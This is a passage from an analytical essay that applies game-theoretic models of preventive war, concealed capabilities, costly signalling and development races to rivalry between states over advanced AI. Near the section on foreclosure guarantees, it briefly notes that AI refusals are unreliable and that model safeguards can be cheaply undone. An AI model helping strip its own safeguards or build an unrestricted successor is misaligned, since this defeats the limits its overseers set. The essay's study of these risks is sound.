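The longer an attack stops B from arming, the larger the share of attacks that are mistaken. In a longer version of the game, an attack prevents B from arming for a fixed number of periods. In one example, the shift in power is 0.3, war destroys 0.4, the cost of arming is 0.5, the chance of detection is 50 percent, and each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. If an attack blocks the programme for one period, 52 percent of attacks hit a state that isn't arming. If it blocks the programme for nine periods, 93 percent do. With the longer block, a weaker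 suspicion is enough to justify an attack, so B arms in 6 percent of periods instead of 41 percent.

Debs and Monteiro developed the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. It fits a secret AI project better than it fits the large commercial laboratories, whose existence nobody doubts.

### A known programme whose progress is uncertain

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) make the opposite assumption, that everyone knows the rival is trying to get a new weapon but nobody knows when it will succeed. Two states make each other offers over an unlimited number of rounds, and either can start a war that ends the game. After each peaceful round, a state acquires the technology with some probability. Once one state has it, the other may become more likely to get it, through spying or because it knows the technology is feasible.

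War is more likely when the shift in power is large, probable and lasting. States respond to the shift they expect, which may be very different from the one that happens. In the two-year example above, A attacks if it thinks B's chance of success next year is above one third. If A puts the chance at 40 percent, it attacks, even though by its own estimate there is a 60 percent chance that B would not have succeeded next year. If A puts the chance at 10 percent a year and keeps waiting, there is a 27 percent chance that B succeeds within three years.

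Something like the second case may have happened in the 1940s. In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe find some evidence that the United States hesitated partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. Other historians emphasise moral doubts and a lack of military preparation.

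In Bas and Coe's model, war can also occur when neither state has the technology, if one is more likely to get it or if both expect a war once either has it. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the declining state fears the poor terms it will have to accept in a future peace. Bas and Coe allow later shifts to favour either side, and a greater chance of future war makes war today more likely. Two governments that both expected advanced AI to lead to war could therefore go to war before either had it.

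Bas and Coe assume that the states can't stop the technology from spreading by agreement, because neither can monitor the other well enough. They also rule out attacks that only delay the programme, mainly for simplicity. They note that a limited attack would probably do less damage than a full war but might have to be repeated.

### When refusing inspection looks like guilt

In Debs and Monteiro's main game, an innocent state can't prove its innocence. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) lets it do so. A weaker state decides whether to build a bomb, and if it hasn't built one, it can open its facilities to prove it. A stronger state has an intelligence system that is right with a known probability between one half and one. If the weaker state refuses inspection, the stronger one reads the intelligence report and decides whether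 to attack.

The stronger state's best outcome is that there is no bomb and no attack. It would rather destroy a real bomb than attack a state without one, and its worst outcome is to leave a real bomb alone. It doesn't know how much the weaker state minds being inspected. Some governments would admit inspectors to avoid an attack. Others would rather be attacked, because an inspection would humiliate them at home or reveal weakness to their enemies. Jelnov and his co-authors cite Saddam Hussein, who did not fully cooperate with inspectors and so helped to create the impression that he might possess banned weapons.

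In equilibrium, there can be a positive probability that the stronger state attacks a weaker state that has built nothing but refuses inspection, even when the intelligence system correctly reports that nothing was built. The stronger state cannot know that the report is correct.

In a simplified example, suppose A strikes if it thinks the chance that its rival has a programme is above 0.4, as in the first row of the threshold table. The rival refuses inspection, and A then puts that chance at 0.6. If A's intelligence is right 60 percent of the time, a report of no programme lowers that estimate only to 0.5, so A strikes. If its intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, the same report lowers the estimate to 0.27, and A holds back.

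Better intelligence makes the stronger state more cautious, even after a report of a bomb. A state that expects to be caught builds less often, so a larger share of positive reports are false alarms. If B builds only one time in ten and the intelligence system is right 80 percent of the time, a positive report means a 31 percent chance of a real programme, which is below A's threshold.

Later versions add more uncertainty. In *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), a state without a bomb may refuse inspection to provoke an attack and win support at home and abroad. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), the target can interfere with the intelligence signal, but only the attacker knows how accurate its intelligence system is. A state with an AI programme might be similarly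 unsure how much of its work a rival's hackers have read.

### What leaders would have to believe about AI

All of these models are about weapons in general or nuclear weapons. The most detailed application of the same logic to AI is by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war to win a monopoly on AGI or deny one to a rival. It is a framework for weighing considerations and has no equilibrium to solve for, so it can't produce a numerical threshold like 0.4. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

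Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out the four variables in the final version. Most of them correspond to something in the models.

- The characteristics of the expected shift in power correspond to *w*₁ − *w*₀, together with how soon the shift comes and how long it lasts.
- The effectiveness of different preventive strategies is the chance that an attack works and the time it buys.
- The costs of those strategies include the risk of escalation to a general war.
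- The perceived inevitability of conflict covers both war and the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. A government that expects either has less to lose by fighting now.

AI's rating on the first variable depends mostly on how quickly it spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If it spreads slowly, as most technologies have, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. AI that improved itself and quickly changed the military balance would be much more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

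Analysts disagree about how long an AI lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages. Fearon doubts that an AI lead would allow one nuclear power to conquer or coerce another. If he is right, the shift in power between such states is small, and neither has much reason for a preventive attack as long as both governments agree with him.

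Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. Bas and Coe describe a similar pattern in New Zealand's Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century, when Maori tribes that had just acquired firearms attacked tribes that had none. A state that already has a powerful weapon may find it easier to attack than a state that is behind, which has to attack a stronger rival. But in Bas and Coe's model, certain conditions must be met for the preventive motive to be greatest when only one side has the weapon, so the comparison may not hold for every AI race.

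The report leads Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to question the common view that policymakers should be told how powerful AI may become, because leaders who are convinced of AI's potential power may be more likely to attack one another. In the threshold model, that conviction raises both the loss a state expects from losing the race and its estimate of a rival's chance of success, so a strike becomes worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion.

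### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast anyone is actually approaching it. He also questions whether everyone shares the fears that the models are built on. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, spy on them, and then put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. In either case, China would lose far less than 100 if it lost the race, and attacking American laboratories would make little sense.

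Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies, each of which changes a different number in the threshold calculation. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to work, for instance by hardening, hiding or duplicating facilities. If a strike means a loss of 20 for the attacker and has only a 50 percent chance of stopping the programme, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Below a 40 percent chance, striking is never worthwhile. The defender must pay for most of this protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. The strategy can also include attacking the rival's offensive forces first, which risks a wider war.

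Under "threaten and respond", a state tries to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Nuclear weapons and large conventional forces probably deter a bombing campaign against a country's data centres, but a threat to start a major war over a small cyberattack is less credible. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI programme may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to both programmes.

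An attack that is unlikely to succeed can still be worthwhile if its cost is low. Suppose a covert operation costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of stopping the programme. It is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.2, half the threshold for the open strike that costs 20 and always works. Mueller therefore considers it very important to be able to identify who carried out an attack. A state that expects its role to stay secret is hard to deter with threats, although attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

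"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or credibly signalling restraint. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Reassurance also reduces the loss a rival expects from coming second. If that loss falls from 100 to 40, the strike with a loss of 20 for the attacker isn't worthwhile at any level of suspicion below certainty.

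The strategies can conflict. A state can't fully protect its laboratories and also reassure a rival by leaving them vulnerable, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller favours measures that conflict less, such as better attribution and more resilient infrastructure, because they add little to a state's power to attack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that governments have less influence over this than companies trying to attract investment do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) extend the argument for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race.

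### Which nuclear assumptions carry over to AI

Models of nuclear proliferation usually assume that a weapons programme needs special facilities, has a recognisable end point, and takes a long time to recover from an attack. None of these assumptions clearly holds for AI.

A state can see a rival's large data centres without knowing what they are for. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated that they are almost impossible to tell apart. Inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data, and so could learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, a state can avoid attack by allowing inspection, but there may be no building it could open to prove that it has no military AI programme. Inspection would also reveal so much that many innocent states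 would refuse it, so refusal would be weak evidence of guilt. A rival that treated it as strong evidence would attack more often than it should.

Nuclear programmes also have an endpoint that other states can usually recognise, such as a bomb test. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to define AGI. The forum post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which gives rivals a reason to act early.

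The same uncertainty can also discourage an attack. Suppose A is sure that B has a programme but not whether B has already finished. If B hasn't finished, A loses 20 by striking but avoids an expected loss of 50. If B has finished, the strike comes too late and A loses 100 when B retaliates. A does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that B has finished is above about 23 percent. Uncertainty about when a programme is finished therefore favours striking very early or not at all, and two governments with different ideas of when that is could disagree about whether it is still early enough to strike.

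Kreps considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI the main danger, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Judging by the proliferation models, however, transparency would let a state wait for evidence, but a faster race would leave it less time to do so. If armed forces needed several years to make use of AGI, as Mueller assumes, a frightened rival could wait to see how the technology was changing the military balance before deciding whether to attack.

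The delay an attack would cause depends on what the AI programme needs. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, destroying them could cause a long delay. In that case, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities. If progress depends more on algorithms and on models that a laboratory can copy to another site, bombing buildings would delay the programme much less. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

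In the longer version of Debs and Monteiro's game, with the numbers used above, A never gains from an attack that lets B start again in the next period, so B arms openly and A tolerates it. If the attack blocks B for one more period, preventive war becomes possible again. A government that overestimates how long a strike would delay its rival could therefore start a war it would have rejected with the right estimate. Deterrence by sabotage depends on the same estimate, since a threat to disable a rival's project does little to deter a rival that expects to rebuild within months.

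## Hiding an AI advantage and signalling restraint

In the models of preventive attack, a government acts on its beliefs about what its rival can do and what its rival wants. The rival can influence the first belief by showing or hiding its AI systems, and the second by trying to prove that it would not use a lead to destroy anyone.

### Weapons that work only while they are secret

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that, unlike most weapons, may stop working once an enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to regain some of their tracking ability. An AI system that found launchers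 through a pattern in their movements would have the same weakness, because the launchers' owner could change the pattern.

A weapon cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. Green and Long compare a hidden weapon to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to prevent a war because the Soviets have not told anyone about it. Slantchev recounts in *Feigning Weakness* that Chinese troops entered North Korea secretly in 1950, which gave them a large tactical advantage but practically ensured that the Americans would not believe China's threats. Schelling thought that an early, conspicuous entry might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop where they were.

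The bargaining model suggests a rough rule for when to reveal. Suppose a secret system raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.55 to 0.75, and A's share in peacetime equals the chance of winning that B thinks it has. Revealing the system raises that share by 0.20 unless B finds a countermeasure. If war comes, a countermeasure takes 0.20 off A's chances. Let *k* be the chance that B finds a countermeasure and *w* the chance of war. Revealing is better for A on average if (1 − *w*)(1 − *k*) is greater than *wk*, which simplifies to

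*k* + *w* < 1.

If war is 10 percent likely, A should reveal the system if a countermeasure is less than 90 percent likely. If a crisis raises the chance of war to 60 percent, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

This fits the main argument of Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). In their account, a long peacetime competition can make it worthwhile for states to signal secret capabilities, though earlier writers mostly saw little reason to do so. The decision depends on how well the adversary could respond and how easily the state could replace what it gave away. Suppose A has a second secret system, so that losing the first would reduce its probability of winning a war by only 0.05. Even with a 60 percent chance of war, A could then reveal the first system as long as a countermeasure was less than about 73 percent likely.

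Two cases from the early 1980s illustrate the extremes of concealment and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet command networks, including those for nuclear forces. The United States gave the Soviets no hint of the programme, apparently because they could have fixed the flaws fairly easily. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. That source was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an overhaul.

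The rule treats B's belief in the system as a pure gain for A, which is wrong if the system threatens B's nuclear forces. In the crisis game, B's threshold for striking fell from 0.75 to 0.375 once it believed that A could find most of its launchers. Hiding such a system reduces A's bargaining power but avoids alarming B. B is then calm only because it is misinformed, and it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Hiding the system can also give A a reason to attack. If A's losses from war are only 0.1, attacking with the secret system is worth 0.65 to A, while peace is worth 0.55.

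A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, American officials let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them misleading details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure, but warns that a very secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions.

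Secrecy can also distort a government's view of its own strength. Many participants in classified American war games lack access to secret programmes, so organisers ask them to trust that the systems will work. One wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust". Officials who encounter a secret AI system this way have little basis for judging whether it could find 95 or 99 percent of a rival's launchers.

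### Uncertainty that states create themselves

Most of the private-information models discussed so far assume that a state has a secret from the start. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and each invest in military capacity before bargaining. Across a large class of models, the states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

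A one-sided example shows how this can happen. A can secretly buy an AI system that costs 0.04 and raises its chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.75. War costs each side 0.1, and B makes a single offer. If B were sure A had bought the system, it would offer 0.65, but A could then skip the purchase and accept the same offer. If B were sure A had not bought it, B would offer 0.45, and A would do better to buy the system and fight, for a payoff of 0.61.

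In equilibrium, A therefore buys the system half the time, and B offers 0.65 80 percent of the time and makes the low offer otherwise. War breaks out 10 percent of the time, when B makes the low offer to a state that has bought the system. On average, both states do as well as they would if A always bought the system openly, because the losses from war equal the savings from skipped purchases. Neither state has a strong reason to insist on openness. Better ways of measuring AI would not remove the uncertainty if states chose not to use them.

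A weak state may keep others unsure whether it is armed because this costs less than acquiring weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may secretly be trying to acquire advanced weapons. Inspectors could verify whether the small power has such weapons, but only if it admits them. The big power's leader may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks if sure that the small power is unarmed, but an armed small power can usually deter such a leader.

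Suppose an opportunist gains 20 by attacking a small power that is unarmed and loses 30 if the small power is armed. It won't attack if it thinks the chance of weapons is above 40 percent, so the small power can be safe without always being armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". Compulsory inspections would remove the doubt and give the small power a stronger reason to arm. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons and leave both countries better off.

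An armed state may also stay silent. The model includes a small chance that the small power's leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, so revealing an arsenal could lead the big power to suspect this and attack. But under ambiguity, some opportunists will attack a state that turns out to be armed. In another equilibrium of the game, the big power can demand inspections. Only opportunists do so, because they need the information and doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack. The demand makes the small power more likely to arm.

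A state with a modest AI programme could try deterrence by doubt, hinting that it had a cyber weapon it could not show. But a hint will not deter a rival that starts out believing nobody can build such a weapon without huge data centres. Different audiences may also draw opposite conclusions from the same hint. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state with one adversary that would attack weakness and another that would pre-empt growing strength. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

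### Announcing a discovery without its methods

AI can also find weaknesses in cryptography, and whoever finds one has to decide how much to reveal. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects any system in use, so publishing the details caused no immediate harm.

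Suppose a company found a weakness in cryptography in current use and announced it without naming the algorithm or the method. Rivals would learn that a capability existed, but not its extent. It would not be a first-strike capability, but a foreign government would still have to guess which of its own systems were exposed and whether the intelligence agencies of the company's home country could exploit the weakness. Two governments could draw very different conclusions from the same announcement, depending on what they already believed about the company and its government.

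An ally could examine the secret and vouch for it. That might persuade other allies, but a rival could suspect the two governments of bluffing together.

In this hypothetical case, users might be able to protect themselves by switching to newer cryptographic standards without knowing how the attack worked. A government worried about its submarines may have no ready-made fix and would need to know much more about how a rival was finding them.

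### Whether openness would be safer

Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps et al., argues that most of the danger on the way to AGI comes from ambiguity. When a state can't tell whether a rival's new technology is defensive, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the rival. She also hopes that AGI would help governments predict how others will interpret their actions, especially if rivals simulated crises using shared protocols.

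Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency, in which governments would see test results, the scale of training runs and similar indicators, while designs stayed secret. She concedes that a state that discloses while its rival hides may lose out, which she calls a "genuine prisoner's dilemma", and that authoritarian states may resist exposure. She also put AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period may be short, but governments would also have little time to build the transparency her argument assumes.

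Even complete openness can make war more likely. Suppose, as in the earlier preventive attack example, that a state attacks if it thinks the chance that its rival has a dangerous programme is above 40 percent. If it puts the chance at 30 percent and learns nothing more, it never attacks. If it learns the truth, it attacks whenever the programme is dangerous, which is 30 percent of the time. A state that starts at 60 percent always attacks if it learns nothing more, and full information cuts the risk of attack to 60 percent. So if the rival's programme is already fixed, openness lowers the risk of attack when suspicion is high and raises it when suspicion is low. Openness helps more if the rival abandons the programme because it expects others to see it.

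Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why states may refuse openness in any case. They draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance with an arms agreement without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. Many possible agreements fail because no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Katzke and Futerman expect agreements on AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

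They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that would be visible by satellite. They also argue that verification need not be perfect. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Unlike in the racing game described earlier, a state does best to hold back if its rival will. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back if *p* is above one in nine.

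That low threshold depends on states agreeing that a race would be disastrous. If a lone racer's payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Seeing a data centre also shows only that a project may exist, not how capable the resulting system would be or whether it could track a submarine. Kreps's indicators have the same limitation, so both proposals are more useful for judging a programme's size than its military value.

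Hiding a project completely could also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can copy an American project and keep pace if their spies can penetrate it, but may resort to force if they cannot. A leading state that protects its secrets well therefore especially needs to convince others of its intentions.

### A game about intentions

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's 1997 signalling model into a four-step game. In Fearon's model, a state tries to prove that it will fight, but here state A tries to prove that it will not use its lead against its rival, B.

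1. A learns its own type. An aggressive A would gain *g* by trampling B, and a restrained A would gain nothing. B doesn't know A's type, but both states accept the same prior probabilities.
2. A chooses a signal with a cost of *m*.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side *c*.
4. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to trample B. B loses *v* if it does, which is more than *c*.

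Both states get 0 from peace, apart from any loss from signalling. Suppose *c* is 20 and *v* is 100. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive. The common prior matters here because a government that thought its own intentions were obvious might see no need for a signal, even though B, starting from a different prior, thought the chance of aggression was 50 percent.

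### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when they reduce A's payoff. The table gives A's payoffs, where *g* is 0 if A is restrained.

| Signal | If B attacks | If A tramples B | If A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *g* − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *g* − *m* | −*m* |
| Instalment cost | −*c* | *g* − *m* | −*m* |
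| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *g* − *m* | 0 |

A sunk cost is one that A pays immediately, whatever it does later. Suppose *g* is 60. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because avoiding the war also lets it gain 60 afterwards. An aggressive A will therefore make any payment that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment.

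Instalment costs are future payments that A must make whether or not it tramples B, such as the cost of maintaining an overseas base. They fail for the same reason. A pays them either way, so trampling is still worth 60 more to an aggressive leader than holding back.

Tying hands means accepting a penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise. A public pledge does this if voters or other countries would punish a leader for breaking it. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive A makes the promise, waits for its advantage and then breaks the promise for a net gain of 10. If the penalty is 70, breaking the promise would bring a net loss of 10, so A keeps it. Peace requires the penalty, *m*, to be at least as large as *g*, A's gain from breaking the promise before the penalty is subtracted.

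Reducible costs are payments that A makes in advance and recovers if it behaves well. The United States might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it trampled anyone. The condition is again that *m* is at least *g*. Unlike a pledge, a deposit doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish A for breaking its word.

None of the four signals separates a restrained leader from an aggressive one in this basic game. Large penalties and deposits give both types the same reason to keep the peace, so B is safe without knowing which type it faces.

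Separation becomes possible if an aggressive leader would also lose an amount *r* by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. Patell and Guest show that tying hands can then separate the types if *r* is at least *c* and *m* is at least *g* + *c*. If *r* is 30 and *m* is 90, for example, an aggressive leader that makes the promise loses 30 whether it keeps or breaks it. It loses only 20 if it refuses and B attacks, so it refuses, and B can tell the two types apart. A reducible cost can work the same way. Sunk and instalment costs still cannot separate the types, because an aggressive leader that has paid them has even more reason to use its advantage.

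But separation is a poor goal for anyone trying to prevent war, because B attacks every aggressive leader in the separating equilibrium. In the basic game, a penalty of 70 prevents war with both types.

### Finding a penalty that is large enough

Nobody knows how to make the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint larger than the gain from dominating the world. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little leverage over a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make breaking the promise more politically damaging by requiring consultation before any use of force. Such a requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI-assisted strike might involve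 no service members and end much sooner.

One proposal for escrow is that the United States could house AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This avoids having to decide when to return a deposit, which is a problem because an aggressive leader could wait to get the money back before breaking the promise. The United States might still try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, and before the host could destroy them.

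Every penalty is subject to what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Suppose A deposits assets worth 70, and an aggressive leader would gain 60 by trampling B. If economic growth makes A value the same assets at only 7, trampling B yields a net gain of 53 after losing the deposit. A could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

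The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. Suppose B believes that A is restrained now but has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before it gets its advantage. B's expected loss from waiting is *pv*, so it holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*v*.

With the numbers above, the limit is 20 percent. If each election has a 10 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive government that stays in power, the cumulative risk is 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three. Because the risk over three elections exceeds the limit, B could attack even if it trusted the current government completely. Regular diplomacy can help by giving B fresh evidence about A's aims. The promise also needs to last only until B catches up or finds another source of security.

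The formula assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will trample B despite the penalty. But in the basic game, a penalty larger than *g* would restrain an aggressive leader whether or not the aggression was new. Changes in leadership are therefore most dangerous when the penalty is too small to deter the new leader or when the new leader can cancel it.

### Making an attack impossible

A stronger form of reassurance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove A's ability to violate B's sovereignty. For example, A might build AI systems that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can often undo its safeguards cheaply. A system that otherwise obeyed A might also help build a successor without the restriction.

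B would have to verify that A's known systems had the promised limits and that A had no hidden systems. That would require openness that states avoid for fear of revealing military secrets.

Another proposal is for "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up a large share of A's arsenal, and A could try to set them off by faking an attack. A rule about location might be easier to check, because a missile that disables itself over B's territory needs only data on its own position, whereas an active shield needs a way to determine who started a war.

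### How doubt makes reassurance easier

These demands are so heavy partly because the game assumes that A will certainly get a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest argue, without calculating it, that a rival who doubts this needs less reassurance, but their payoffs can be used to calculate how much less.

Let *s* be B's estimate of the chance that such an advantage is possible, and assume that A will get it if it is possible. Let *t* be B's estimate of the chance that A would then trample B. B holds back if *stv* is at most *c*, that is, if *st* is at most 0.2. To find the penalty this requires, suppose B thinks that A's gain from trampling is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A penalty of *m* then restrains every leader whose gain is below *m*.

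| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible (*s*) | Highest chance of trampling B can tolerate (*t*) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 40% | 60 |
| 25% | 80% | 20 |
| 20% or less | 100% | 0 |

A government that is certain about the technology needs four times as large a penalty as one that puts the chance at 25 percent, so a public pledge backed by a consultation law might be enough for a sceptical rival.

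But a promise of restraint can also convince B that A is closer to an AI advantage, and the promise may then not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose B starts with *s* at 25 percent and *t* at 70 percent. It estimates a 17.5 percent chance that A will trample it, and holds back. A then announces strict new rules for AI-derived weapons. B worries less about A's intentions and lowers *t* to 50 percent, but it also infers that such weapons may be close and raises *s* to 50 percent. Its estimate rises to 25 percent, so it attacks.

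Patell and Guest recognise that their proposals for tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes carry this risk, but they expect the benefits to outweigh it because new rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near. If a rival is still sceptical about AI, general limits on the use of force may be safer than rules that single out AI weapons, because general limits reveal less about what A expects its laboratories to produce.

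## Races to develop advanced AI first

Several researchers have modelled races between two states to develop AI. Their models need less adapting than models of missiles or surprise attack because they were designed for AI, but they do not describe military crises. The states choose how fast to build an AI system, how carefully to make it safe, or when to deploy it, and neither can attack the other. "Preemption" in this literature usually means deploying first.

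### When it pays to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and instability between great powers.

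Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Since *A* and *B* now stand for payoffs, the countries are states 1 and 2.

| | State 2 keeps to baseline | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 keeps to baseline | 6, 6 | 4.4 − *c*, 7.6 − *c* |
| State 1 accelerates | 7.6 − *c*, 4.4 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

If state 2 keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises state 1's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7. That is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and it costs *c*. State 1 therefore accelerates against a restrained rival if

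(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If state 2 accelerates, state 1 loses *c* whatever it does. Accelerating still adds 1.6, so state 1 always does it.

When *c* is below 1.6, both states accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had, as in the racing game described earlier. When *c* is above 1.6, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but it depends on trust. A state does better to hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1.6/*c*. With *c* at 2, it must be more than 80 percent sure. The threshold of one in nine that Katzke and Futerman found in their example would require a *c* of about 14 here.

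These results assume that each state chooses once. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round and each state can respond to the other's earlier choices. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, ordinary AI progress brings no returns along the way, and both states accelerate permanently once either does. A state that accelerates first then has only a 10 percent chance of benefiting from its head start before the rival responds, so restraint is an equilibrium if *c* is above 0.16, compared with 1.6 when each state chooses once. Repetition didn't help Fearon's gunslingers, because the first shot could end the game, but it helps here as long as AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and each state can see what the other is doing.

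### When one state doubts the danger

The RAND model gives both states the same perceptions of risks and benefits, and differing perceptions are listed as a subject for future work. To extend the model to that case, suppose state 1 believes that *c* is 1, state 2 believes that it is 2, and each knows what the other believes.

State 1 worries less about AI. Its estimate is below 1.6, so it accelerates whatever state 2 does. State 2 would hold back if state 1 did, but it knows state 1 will accelerate, so it accelerates too. State 1 expects a payoff of 5 and state 2 expects 4, while each would have received 6 if both had held back.

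Disagreement about the prize has the same effect. If both states agree that *c* is 2 but state 1 thinks being first is worth 20, state 1's boundary rises from 1.6 to 3.6, so state 1 accelerates and state 2 follows.

Warning the government that is more worried about AI risk would therefore achieve nothing in this game. State 1, the less worried government, has to change its mind, and shared safety research might not persuade it if the two governments have different priors.

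The extension gives a more hopeful result when the game repeats. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI and each state can see the other's choices, the states' estimates of the danger, 1 and 2, are both far above the 0.16 needed for restraint, so they can hold back without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Disagreement does the most harm when AGI is close or when a state can accelerate in secret.

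### A catastrophe that both sides share

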